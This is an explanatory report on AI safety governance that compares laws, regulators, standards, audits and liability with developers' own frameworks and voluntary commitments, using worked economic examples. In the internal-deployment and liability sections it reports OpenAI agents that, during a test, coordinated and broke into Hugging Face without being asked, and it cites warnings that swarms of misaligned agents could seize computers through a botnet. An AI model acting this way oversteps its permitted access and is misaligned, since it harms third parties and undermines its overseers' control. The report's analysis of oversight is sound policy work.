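# Regulators, laws and industry standards as sources of AI safety, compared with developers' own measures

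## Who sets, checks and enforces safety rules for AI products

The safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) product depends partly on its developer, who chooses what data to train on, which dangers to test for and when to release. It also depends on the legislatures, regulators, standards bodies, auditors and courts that can constrain those choices. Their power to do so varies by place. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI. In the United States, as of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers, and the leading companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

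An AI model, the trained core of a product, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. The product, which engineers and lawyers often call a system, is one or more models plus everything else a customer needs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. An agent is a model with extra software and tools, such as a browser or a memory, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A filter that blocks harmful requests is usually part of the product, so someone who obtains only the model can use it without the filter.

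A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, which they usually base on computing power and revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, gives the threshold in California and New York as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, the heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations. This tenfold difference matters a good deal because, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen more between the two.

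A safety test checks whether a model can or will do something dangerous, and whether its safeguards work. Testers might ask a model for help with a biological weapon, then try to persuade it if it refuses. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and also describes its abilities and safeguards. A safety framework is a more general document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for, what level of danger triggers action and what it will then do.

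### The three jobs

Any safety rule involves three jobs: writing the rule, checking whether the developer complies, and acting on a breach. With a speed limit, a legislature writes the rule, the police check compliance and a court acts on breaches. With AI, a single company may do all three jobs for its own models, or outsiders may take over one and leave the rest to the company.

| Form of control | Who writes the rule | Who checks compliance | Who acts on a breach |
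|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-regulation**: safety rules that a developer, or an industry acting together, writes and polices itself | The developer or industry group | The same people, sometimes with an outsider they hire | The developer's managers or board, or the industry group |
| **Voluntary commitment**: a public promise with no statutory penalty of its own | Companies, often with a government as broker | The companies, plus any journalists and researchers who look | Customers, investors and voters, through pressure |
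| **Management-based regulation**: law that requires a company to write a risk plan and follow it | A legislature writes the duty; the company writes most of the plan | The company, with a regulator reading what it files | A regulator or public prosecutor, usually by seeking a fine |
| **Technical standard**: a written specification from a standards body such as ISO | A committee of experts, many from industry | The maker or a certification body | The certifier; a regulator, customer or court if a law or contract relies on the standard |
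| **Audit**: an outside party's examination of whether a developer does what a rule, or its own framework, requires | Someone else: a legislature, a standards body or the developer | The auditor | Whoever receives the audit and has power over the developer |
| **Government approval**: permission that a company needs before it may sell | A legislature and an agency | The agency, using the maker's evidence or its own tests | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
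| **Liability**: the duty to pay for harm one has caused | Legislatures and courts, mostly as general duties such as reasonable care | The injured party's lawyers, after the harm | A court |

In practice, several parties share the work of setting, checking and enforcing safety rules. A law can require a safety plan, name a standard the plan must meet and provide for an audit, while injured customers keep their right to sue. An audit only checks whether a rule is being met, so its value depends on how demanding the rule is and what happens after a bad result. Legislators have found it hard to agree on whether to require outside checks. According to CSIS, lawmakers in California and New York put mandatory outside evaluation into their bills and then removed it, while those in Illinois kept it.

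### One chatbot, from training to sale

Suppose a company trains its own frontier model and wants to sell accountants a chatbot built on it. It first collects data and pre-trains the model, a long stage in which the model picks up general patterns. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody outside the company has seen the model yet, but safety rules can already apply. The company's own framework may require tests at intervals and a halt if the results are bad. A law that defines its scope by computing power can also apply, because the company crosses the threshold during training.

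Post-training comes next. Staff refine the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, alternating between refining and testing. Outside testers can take part if the company lets them or a law requires it to. According to CSIS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

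The company then turns the model into a product, with filters, a chat window and a link to bookkeeping software. Technical standards have the most influence at this stage, since a cautious accounting firm may refuse to buy a product without a certificate. Release is the natural point for government approval. In the United States, a chatbot for accountants doesn't need approval, though some medical software does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes mandatory third-party testing for the most powerful models and a government power to block or reverse their release, modeled on aviation regulation.

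After the sale, the company can monitor how people use the chatbot and make updates, auditors can check whether the company follows the framework, and the law may require reports of serious incidents. Liability comes last, once someone has suffered a loss, but a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to test more before it sells.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the seller did not train the model. If a small software firm rents access to someone else's model and builds the accounting chatbot around it, a frontier law binds the model's developer, while the contract with the accountants binds the small firm. A court may have to decide which of them caused a given mistake.

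### Use inside the company

A company's own engineers will probably use a new model to write code and run experiments long before outside users, such as accountants, see it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them.

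Rules modelled on product safety miss companies' internal use of their own AI models because the rules apply only once a product enters the market. They assume that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from customers. Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a model may have access to private code or permission to start training runs, which no customer would get. Outsiders also see much less of internal use, because a public chatbot generates complaints, press stories and independent research, while a regulator learns about an internal one mainly from what the company discloses. Regulators in some other industries get earlier access. US nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

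In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, recounts that the company's agents began communicating with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find answers. A rule that applies only from the point of sale would not have covered this test, nor would it cover everyday internal work.

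Laws cover the internal use of AI models unevenly. California and New York address it, though Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines key words such as "extensively". A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only after external release. Kwon and Casper read the EU AI Act's phrase about putting a system into service for "own use" as suggesting that the Act covers internal use, with a narrow exception for scientific research, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. Amodei's latest proposal would close the gap by requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

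### Three reasons people invoke outside control

People who call for outside control of AI are often making quite different claims.

One purpose of outside checks is to reassure buyers, who cannot inspect a model's training themselves. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, partly serves this purpose. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to developing technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the audits and reviews "should give people more confidence". Whether the audits and reviews justify that confidence depends on whether those conducting them are free to report a failure and what standard they use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes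 that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

A company may be willing to spend time and money on safety but fear that competitors will not, so it asks the government to bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. He prefers regulation to a voluntary agreement because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar position that month, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. The American Conservative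 argues that such rules favor established companies, since a newcomer may be unable to afford them. The same rule can restrain careless competitors and protect established companies, so a company's support for a law is weak evidence that the law would make anyone safer.

The remaining claim is that even sincere promises are not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, wrote in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Some developers now partly agree. Amodei writes in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he argues that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which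 the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) settled on a "trust but verify" approach, which draws on the industry's expertise but has someone independent check its safety claims.

A legal duty will not necessarily succeed where a promise failed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that an unwilling company would find hard to game. His objection concerns the job of checking, which a legislature can leave unfilled just as a company can.

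### What would count as evidence that a control works

Claims that a control "works" conflate three things: adoption (a document or procedure exists), compliance (people follow it) and effect (harm is lower than it would be without the control). Each is harder to establish than the one before, and most of the available evidence concerns adoption.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is solid evidence of adoption. They had much less evidence of compliance. Few outsiders had assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments had found that companies kept them unevenly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was too early to assess how new legal requirements would change either risk management or actual harm.

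A law's effect is difficult to measure because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the law. Suppose the accounting chatbot gives seriously wrong tax advice in 40 of every 10,000 conversations in the year before a new law and in 25 the year after. If a similar chatbot in a country without the law went from 40 to 28 over the same period because newer models make fewer mistakes, the law accounts for only about 3 of the drop of 15.

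Even that estimate assumes the two products would otherwise have improved at the same rate. It will be too low if the foreign developer also sells in the regulated country and applies one safety policy everywhere. The effect of voluntary schemes is hard to estimate because the companies that join may already have been more careful. Incident counts can also mislead, because a law that requires reporting tends to raise the number of known incidents even if the true number falls. And since models keep gaining abilities, total harm could rise even while a control prevents much of it.

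Outcomes are almost useless for judging whether a control prevents rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year without a control and a 1% chance with it. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is then about 82% without the control and about 90% with it, so a decade with no catastrophe is weak evidence that the control works, even though it halves the yearly risk.

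Policymakers who waited for direct proof would therefore wait a long time. Bommasani and colleagues argue that they should also use modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, rather than restrict themselves to harms already observed or expect the randomised trials that medicine relies on. Such evidence can show that a control is capable of working, which is weaker than showing that it has worked. Records of particular decisions help to show the latter, such as a release that a company postponed after an outside test, or a flaw that engineers fixed after an auditor found it. The company might have caught the flaw by itself, but its own earlier test results can often settle whether it would have.

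## Why a developer may spend too little on safety, and why a regulator may misjudge

A developer pays for its own safety work, but other people may bear much of the harm if its model goes wrong. Economists can use simple arithmetic to work out how much this leads the developer to underspend, and how accurate a regulator must be for a rule to improve matters.

### What a developer would choose to spend

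Let x be the developer's spending on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society bears both the spending and the harm, so the best x minimises x + p(x)h. The developer minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the part of the harm it expects to pay for. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used this setup in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his version, L is the probability of a lawsuit multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

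Suppose an accident would do $1,000 million of harm, the company has $200 million in assets, and victims would sue and win 80% of the time. L is then $160 million. Suppose also that the chance of an accident is 0.1/(1 + x), where x is safety spending in millions of dollars. The chance is 10% with no spending, and each extra million reduces it by less than the one before.

Society's total cost is x + 100/(1 + x), which is lowest at x = 9, where spending one more million would cut expected harm by about one million. The developer's own cost is x + 16/(1 + x), which is lowest at x = 3.

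| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| 3 (developer's choice) | 2.5% | 25 | 28 | 7 |
| 9 (best for society) | 1% | 10 | 19 | 10.6 |
| 24 | 0.4% | 4 | 28 | 24.6 |

The developer in this example knows the risk exactly and still spends a third of the ideal amount. Raising its spending from 3 to 9 would save society 9 overall but leave the developer 3.6 worse off.

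### How accurate a regulator has to be

A regulator that knew all these numbers could require spending of 9, but in practice it has to guess. Requiring less than 3 changes nothing, because the developer already spends that much. Requiring 24 makes accidents very rare but brings the total cost back to 28, the same as with no rule. So a rule lowers the total cost only if it requires spending between 3 and 24.

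A regulator would require 24 if it believed an accident would do harm of 6,250, so it can overestimate the harm about sixfold before its rule becomes worse than no rule. But x stands for money spent on measures that work. If the regulator requires 9 and the developer spends it on paperwork, society pays 9 and the chance of an accident doesn't change.

AI also changes faster than law. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Suppose a new model is four times as likely to cause an accident at any level of spending. The best level of spending rises to 19, with a total cost of 39. If the required minimum stays at 9, the total cost is 49. Left alone, the developer would have chosen 7, at a total cost of 57, so an outdated minimum can still be worth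 having even when it is much too low.

One rule also has to cover companies that pose different risks. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets a single standard. In his numerical example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard suits a party that would cause $55,000 in harm, so parties below that figure have to spend too much and those above it may spend too little. AI laws that rely on computing power have this problem, since two models trained with equal amounts of computing can differ a lot in what they can do and how well their developers have safeguarded them.

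### Choosing between regulation and liability

Liability avoids some of these problems because the company decides how careful to be and pays afterwards if it was wrong. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it can avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

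Liability works well when whoever creates a danger understands it better than any official could. Shavell's example is someone who cuts down a tree next to a neighbour's garage. Frontier developers have a similar advantage. Thomas notes that details of training data and safety tests are proprietary or exist only as insiders' know-how, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them.

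Still, developers don't know p(x) very well either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to, and Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A government may also know things a developer doesn't, such as which groups are trying to acquire biological weapons. In an extension of his model, Shavell shows that regulation gains an advantage when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

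A large developer can pay for all the harm done by wrong tax advice, but not for a catastrophe. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company has no financial reason to care about losses beyond what it is worth. Lawyers call a company facing such losses judgment-proof, and Thomas expects AI developers to discount the threat of lawsuits for this reason. He adds that some of the harms developers warn of would be irreversible, so even a company able to pay could not undo them.

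**Escaping lawsuits.** In Shavell's examples, liability is weak when a harm is hard to trace, slow to appear, or so dispersed that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. AI can cause all three kinds of harm. If a criminal writes malicious software with a chatbot's help, the victim may never learn which chatbot it was, and the best evidence may be in the developer's logs. A million users who each lose $20 have little reason to sue individually. But a business that loses a lot of money through a product it bought under contract knows whom to sue.

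Liability can cost less to administer than regulation, because courts have work to do only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This is a reason to rely on liability for the many small firms that build products on other companies' models. The saving matters less for frontier AI, which has few developers. Thomas expects that an industry body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 for FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

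Liability therefore seems a reasonable main control for everyday errors that a customer can notice and trace, but a poor one for catastrophes. Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, and that a regulator can then set a lower minimum because the fear of lawsuits leads many companies to exceed it. In his example, the best standard under regulation alone is $86.12 of spending on care. When liability is added, the best standard falls to $70 if companies have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued. If they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, lawsuits add nothing and the standard stays at $86.12. Catastrophic AI risk looks more like the second case, so a legislature that set a light minimum and relied on lawsuits for further safety would probably get too little.

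### The race between two developers

All of this would hold even for a developer with no competitors. Competition gives it another reason to underspend, because safety work takes time as well as money. Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The numbers below show what each choice is worth to them.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
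| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better for A by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty F on any developer that rushes and detects rushing with probability q, so the expected penalty is qF. A's payoff from rushing falls to 4 − qF if B is careful and to 1 − qF if B rushes, so A will choose to be careful only if qF is greater than 1. If each point is worth $100 million and the regulator catches one case in four, the fine has to exceed $400 million.

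Outside evaluators with good access to a company raise q but don't change F. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, makes a similar point in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), saying that outside testers can find problems but companies also need to be obliged to fix them. As an alternative to a fine, Thomas suggests that a regulatory body could suspend a model released in breach of its rules, which would hurt the developer most when the release is most valuable.

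The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, A is careful and gets 0, while B rushes and gets 4. This is why American developers worry about having to follow rules that their Chinese competitors can ignore, and why Amodei's plan ends with international coordination.

The payoffs in the table are assumptions, and different ones lead to different policies. If each developer fears a disaster enough that rushing alone is worth only 2 to it, each will be careful when it is confident that the other will be, and will rush when it isn't. Reliable inspection might then be enough without any fine. Even with the table's payoffs, two developers who face the same choice repeatedly can both stay careful if each threatens to rush forever after the other rushes once, and each values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. This requires them to see what the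 other is doing. It also fails if one of them expects a single lead to decide the whole contest, as some people in the industry believe about AI that improves itself.

There is some evidence that competition has this effect on real developers. Thomas reports that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release, and that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's explanation is the most flattering one for the company, so it doesn't prove that competition was the only reason.

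### Developers ask for regulation

In the game, even a purely selfish developer would want a rule that bound both developers, because its payoff would rise from 1 to 3. But it would keep rushing until the rule took effect. A company that asks for regulation while it races may therefore be consistent, and its request is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

Several companies made such requests in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" makes AI's risks more acute. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators on its own, and Amodei also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Some of this coordination would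 need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

OpenAI had made its own appeal a few days earlier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and acknowledged that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. He asked Congress for:

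- common requirements for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity
- incident reporting
- an obligation on developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates human intent or set limits

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds to this list a mandatory alignment test before deployment. Lehane's post mentions such a test only as something OpenAI already runs on its Astra model before wider internal use. The difference matters because a legal bar on deploying a model that fails the test would constrain a company racing its competitors far more than a duty to report would.

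OpenAI's appeal for regulation was a less sudden change than NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* suggests. The article describes the appeal as a reversal and notes that OpenAI endorsed some California bills it had previously lobbied against. In June, however, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had already called for more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. The week after Lehane's post, the company backed the requirement for independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

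Altman was more optimistic about what companies could do without a law. In remarks quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He said the company now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. He also acknowledged that such measures slow a company down. If he is right that companies will slow down without being forced to, the payoffs in the table are too pessimistic.

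Critics doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition leads to a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in slowing everyone down at once. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Lehane responds to the worry that such rules protect established companies by saying they should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. That would spare small firms, though perhaps not a new company trying to reach the frontier.

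### The case for leaving more to developers

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, grants that frontier companies have strong incentives, besides the threat of lawsuits, to avoid failures that would damage their reputations and provoke regulation. If fear of losing customers raises L from 160 to 640 in the worked example, the developer spends 7 without any rule, and society's total cost is 19.5, close to the minimum of 19. A rule would then help only if it required spending between 7 and 11.5. A regulator who overestimated the harm by 60% would set a rule that raised the total cost. So the better a developer's own incentives are, the more accurate a regulator has to be to improve on them.

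Amodei believes this effect is very strong among AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of its importance. He also thinks the standard at the top is still far too low. Amodei concedes that the mechanism works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

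Business customers can apply pressure more directly, by testing a product, negotiating a contract and changing suppliers. Lehane argues that people and institutions won't adopt AI they don't trust, which would make safety a commercial necessity. This pressure should work well for faults that hurt the buyer. An accounting firm will leave a supplier whose chatbot gets tax law wrong. It has much less reason to leave if the same model could help a stranger attack a power station, and it probably wouldn't know about that risk. Concern for reputation also has limited effect, because a company can't lose more than its whole value. For a large enough catastrophe, L remains far below h however much the company cares about its name.

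Some safety work pays for itself. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* lists a similar explanation for voluntary environmental programmes, namely that pollution may be a sign of wasteful production, so cutting it also cuts costs. A law adds little to safety work of this kind, but it can add more where a precaution only delays a release or makes the product less useful.

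Developers' technical knowledge is a good reason to involve them in writing the rules, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to them, since the developer in the worked example knew everything and still chose 3. Thomas proposes an industry body with compulsory membership, whose rules a government agency can change or reject. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar American standards body in July 2026, and Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September.

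Companies may also regulate themselves to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because political campaigns are costly for the public, a company can make one not worthwhile by improving voluntarily. Suppose a law would require the developer in the earlier example, which spends 3, to spend 9. The law would cut expected harm from 25 to 10. If campaigning for it would cost the public 2.5, the developer can prevent the campaign by spending 7, because expected harm is then 12.5 and the law would reduce it by only another 2.5. The developer's expected cost is 9, compared with 10.6 under the law. Society is also better off, because it saves the cost of the campaign. But if campaigning would cost 10, the developer can prevent it by spending only 4.

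Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases as membership rose. The proxy is imperfect because places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who care about pollution. The safety of an AI model is also much harder to measure than chemical releases, so an AI company could more easily head off a law with steps that look good but do little.

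The public requests of September 2026 fit this theory only partly. The theory predicts the talks about an industry standards body, which took place while Congress was considering legislation. But a company trying to avoid a law would not normally ask for one, although it might if it expected some law anyway and wanted to influence the contents. In either case, the voluntary effort depends on a credible threat of regulation. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI and passed no rules of its own, developers would have one less reason to restrain themselves.

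## Developers' own safety measures and how well their promises hold

The largest AI developers began testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing safety policies before any law required it. Outsiders learn about this work mostly from the companies' own documents, so they know much more about what a company has promised than about what its staff do.

### What developers do without a law

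Developers usually start by testing for dangerous abilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most developers watch for two to four kinds of danger, chosen from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model.

If a model has such abilities, the developer adds safeguards on its use. Engineers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and look for accounts that keep trying to get around the filters. Someone who steals the weights escapes the filters and can retrain the model to stop refusing, so developers also need good security, including limits on how many employees can access the weights.

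Staged release means giving a model to a few people, or releasing a weaker version, before giving the full model to everyone. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published larger and larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. Developers also publish a system card with the release. At a few companies, directors oversee these decisions. Stelling and colleagues found board-level oversight of AI risk at only three of the twelve companies they studied.

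Outsiders can check some of these measures much more easily than others. Anyone with an account can try to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, but only insiders know who can copy the model's weights.

### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has had two versions. The second, from April 2025, works like this:

1. OpenAI decides which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The tracked dangers are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
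2. Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it needs them during development too.
3. Staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group.
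4. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections they plan to use.
5. The advisory group judges which thresholds the model has reached and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. It then recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

After a major release, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead.

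Suppose tests show that a new model has reached High in biology, and that its filters block 98% of testers' attempts to get help with a weapon. The framework sets no minimum block rate, so the advisory group has to judge whether 98% is enough, and the leadership can disagree with the group or decide without it. A reader of the framework could therefore predict which reports the staff would write, but not whether OpenAI would release the model.

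Anthropic had a similar procedure in the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues examined. Its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not promise to protect people who used it.

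### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in a three-page document. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to reward people who report weaknesses. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

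Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text, and searched the 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

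The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

Scores for particular promises varied even more. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they didn't make audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 84%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The detailed results put the average at 23% because they give Palantir full marks instead of zero.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

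A zero in this study means that the search found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting. Security is especially hard to assess from public evidence, because a careful company might keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping attackers. I therefore expect actual practice on weight security to be better than 17%, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

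High scores can also mislead. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores can't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, because the search included actions from the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, and the study had no comparison group of companies that didn't sign.

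### What the frameworks commit companies to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. A few more companies signed later. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had published a framework, but six others that had promised one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

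Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas and another the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

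Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified.

These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A more useful number is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, Nvidia promised regular safety drills, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promised annual outside audits and set up a management committee for AI risk. Since at least one company had already committed to each of these practices, it is hard to argue that they are all impractical. However, a practice that suits one company may not suit another, and G42's high marks on some criteria are less convincing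 because SaferAI helped write its framework.

The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well for clearly defined thresholds that are too high for any dangerous model to reach. It could also score well and then ignore its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after the model, left them out.

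Rankings also depend on what the assessors examine. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which covers safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, but a framework is only one part of a company's safety work.

### How the promises change

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength, consequences, public disclosure or the person responsible for it. Eight of the revisions came with some explanation from the company, and for these Zhu asked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn of each change.

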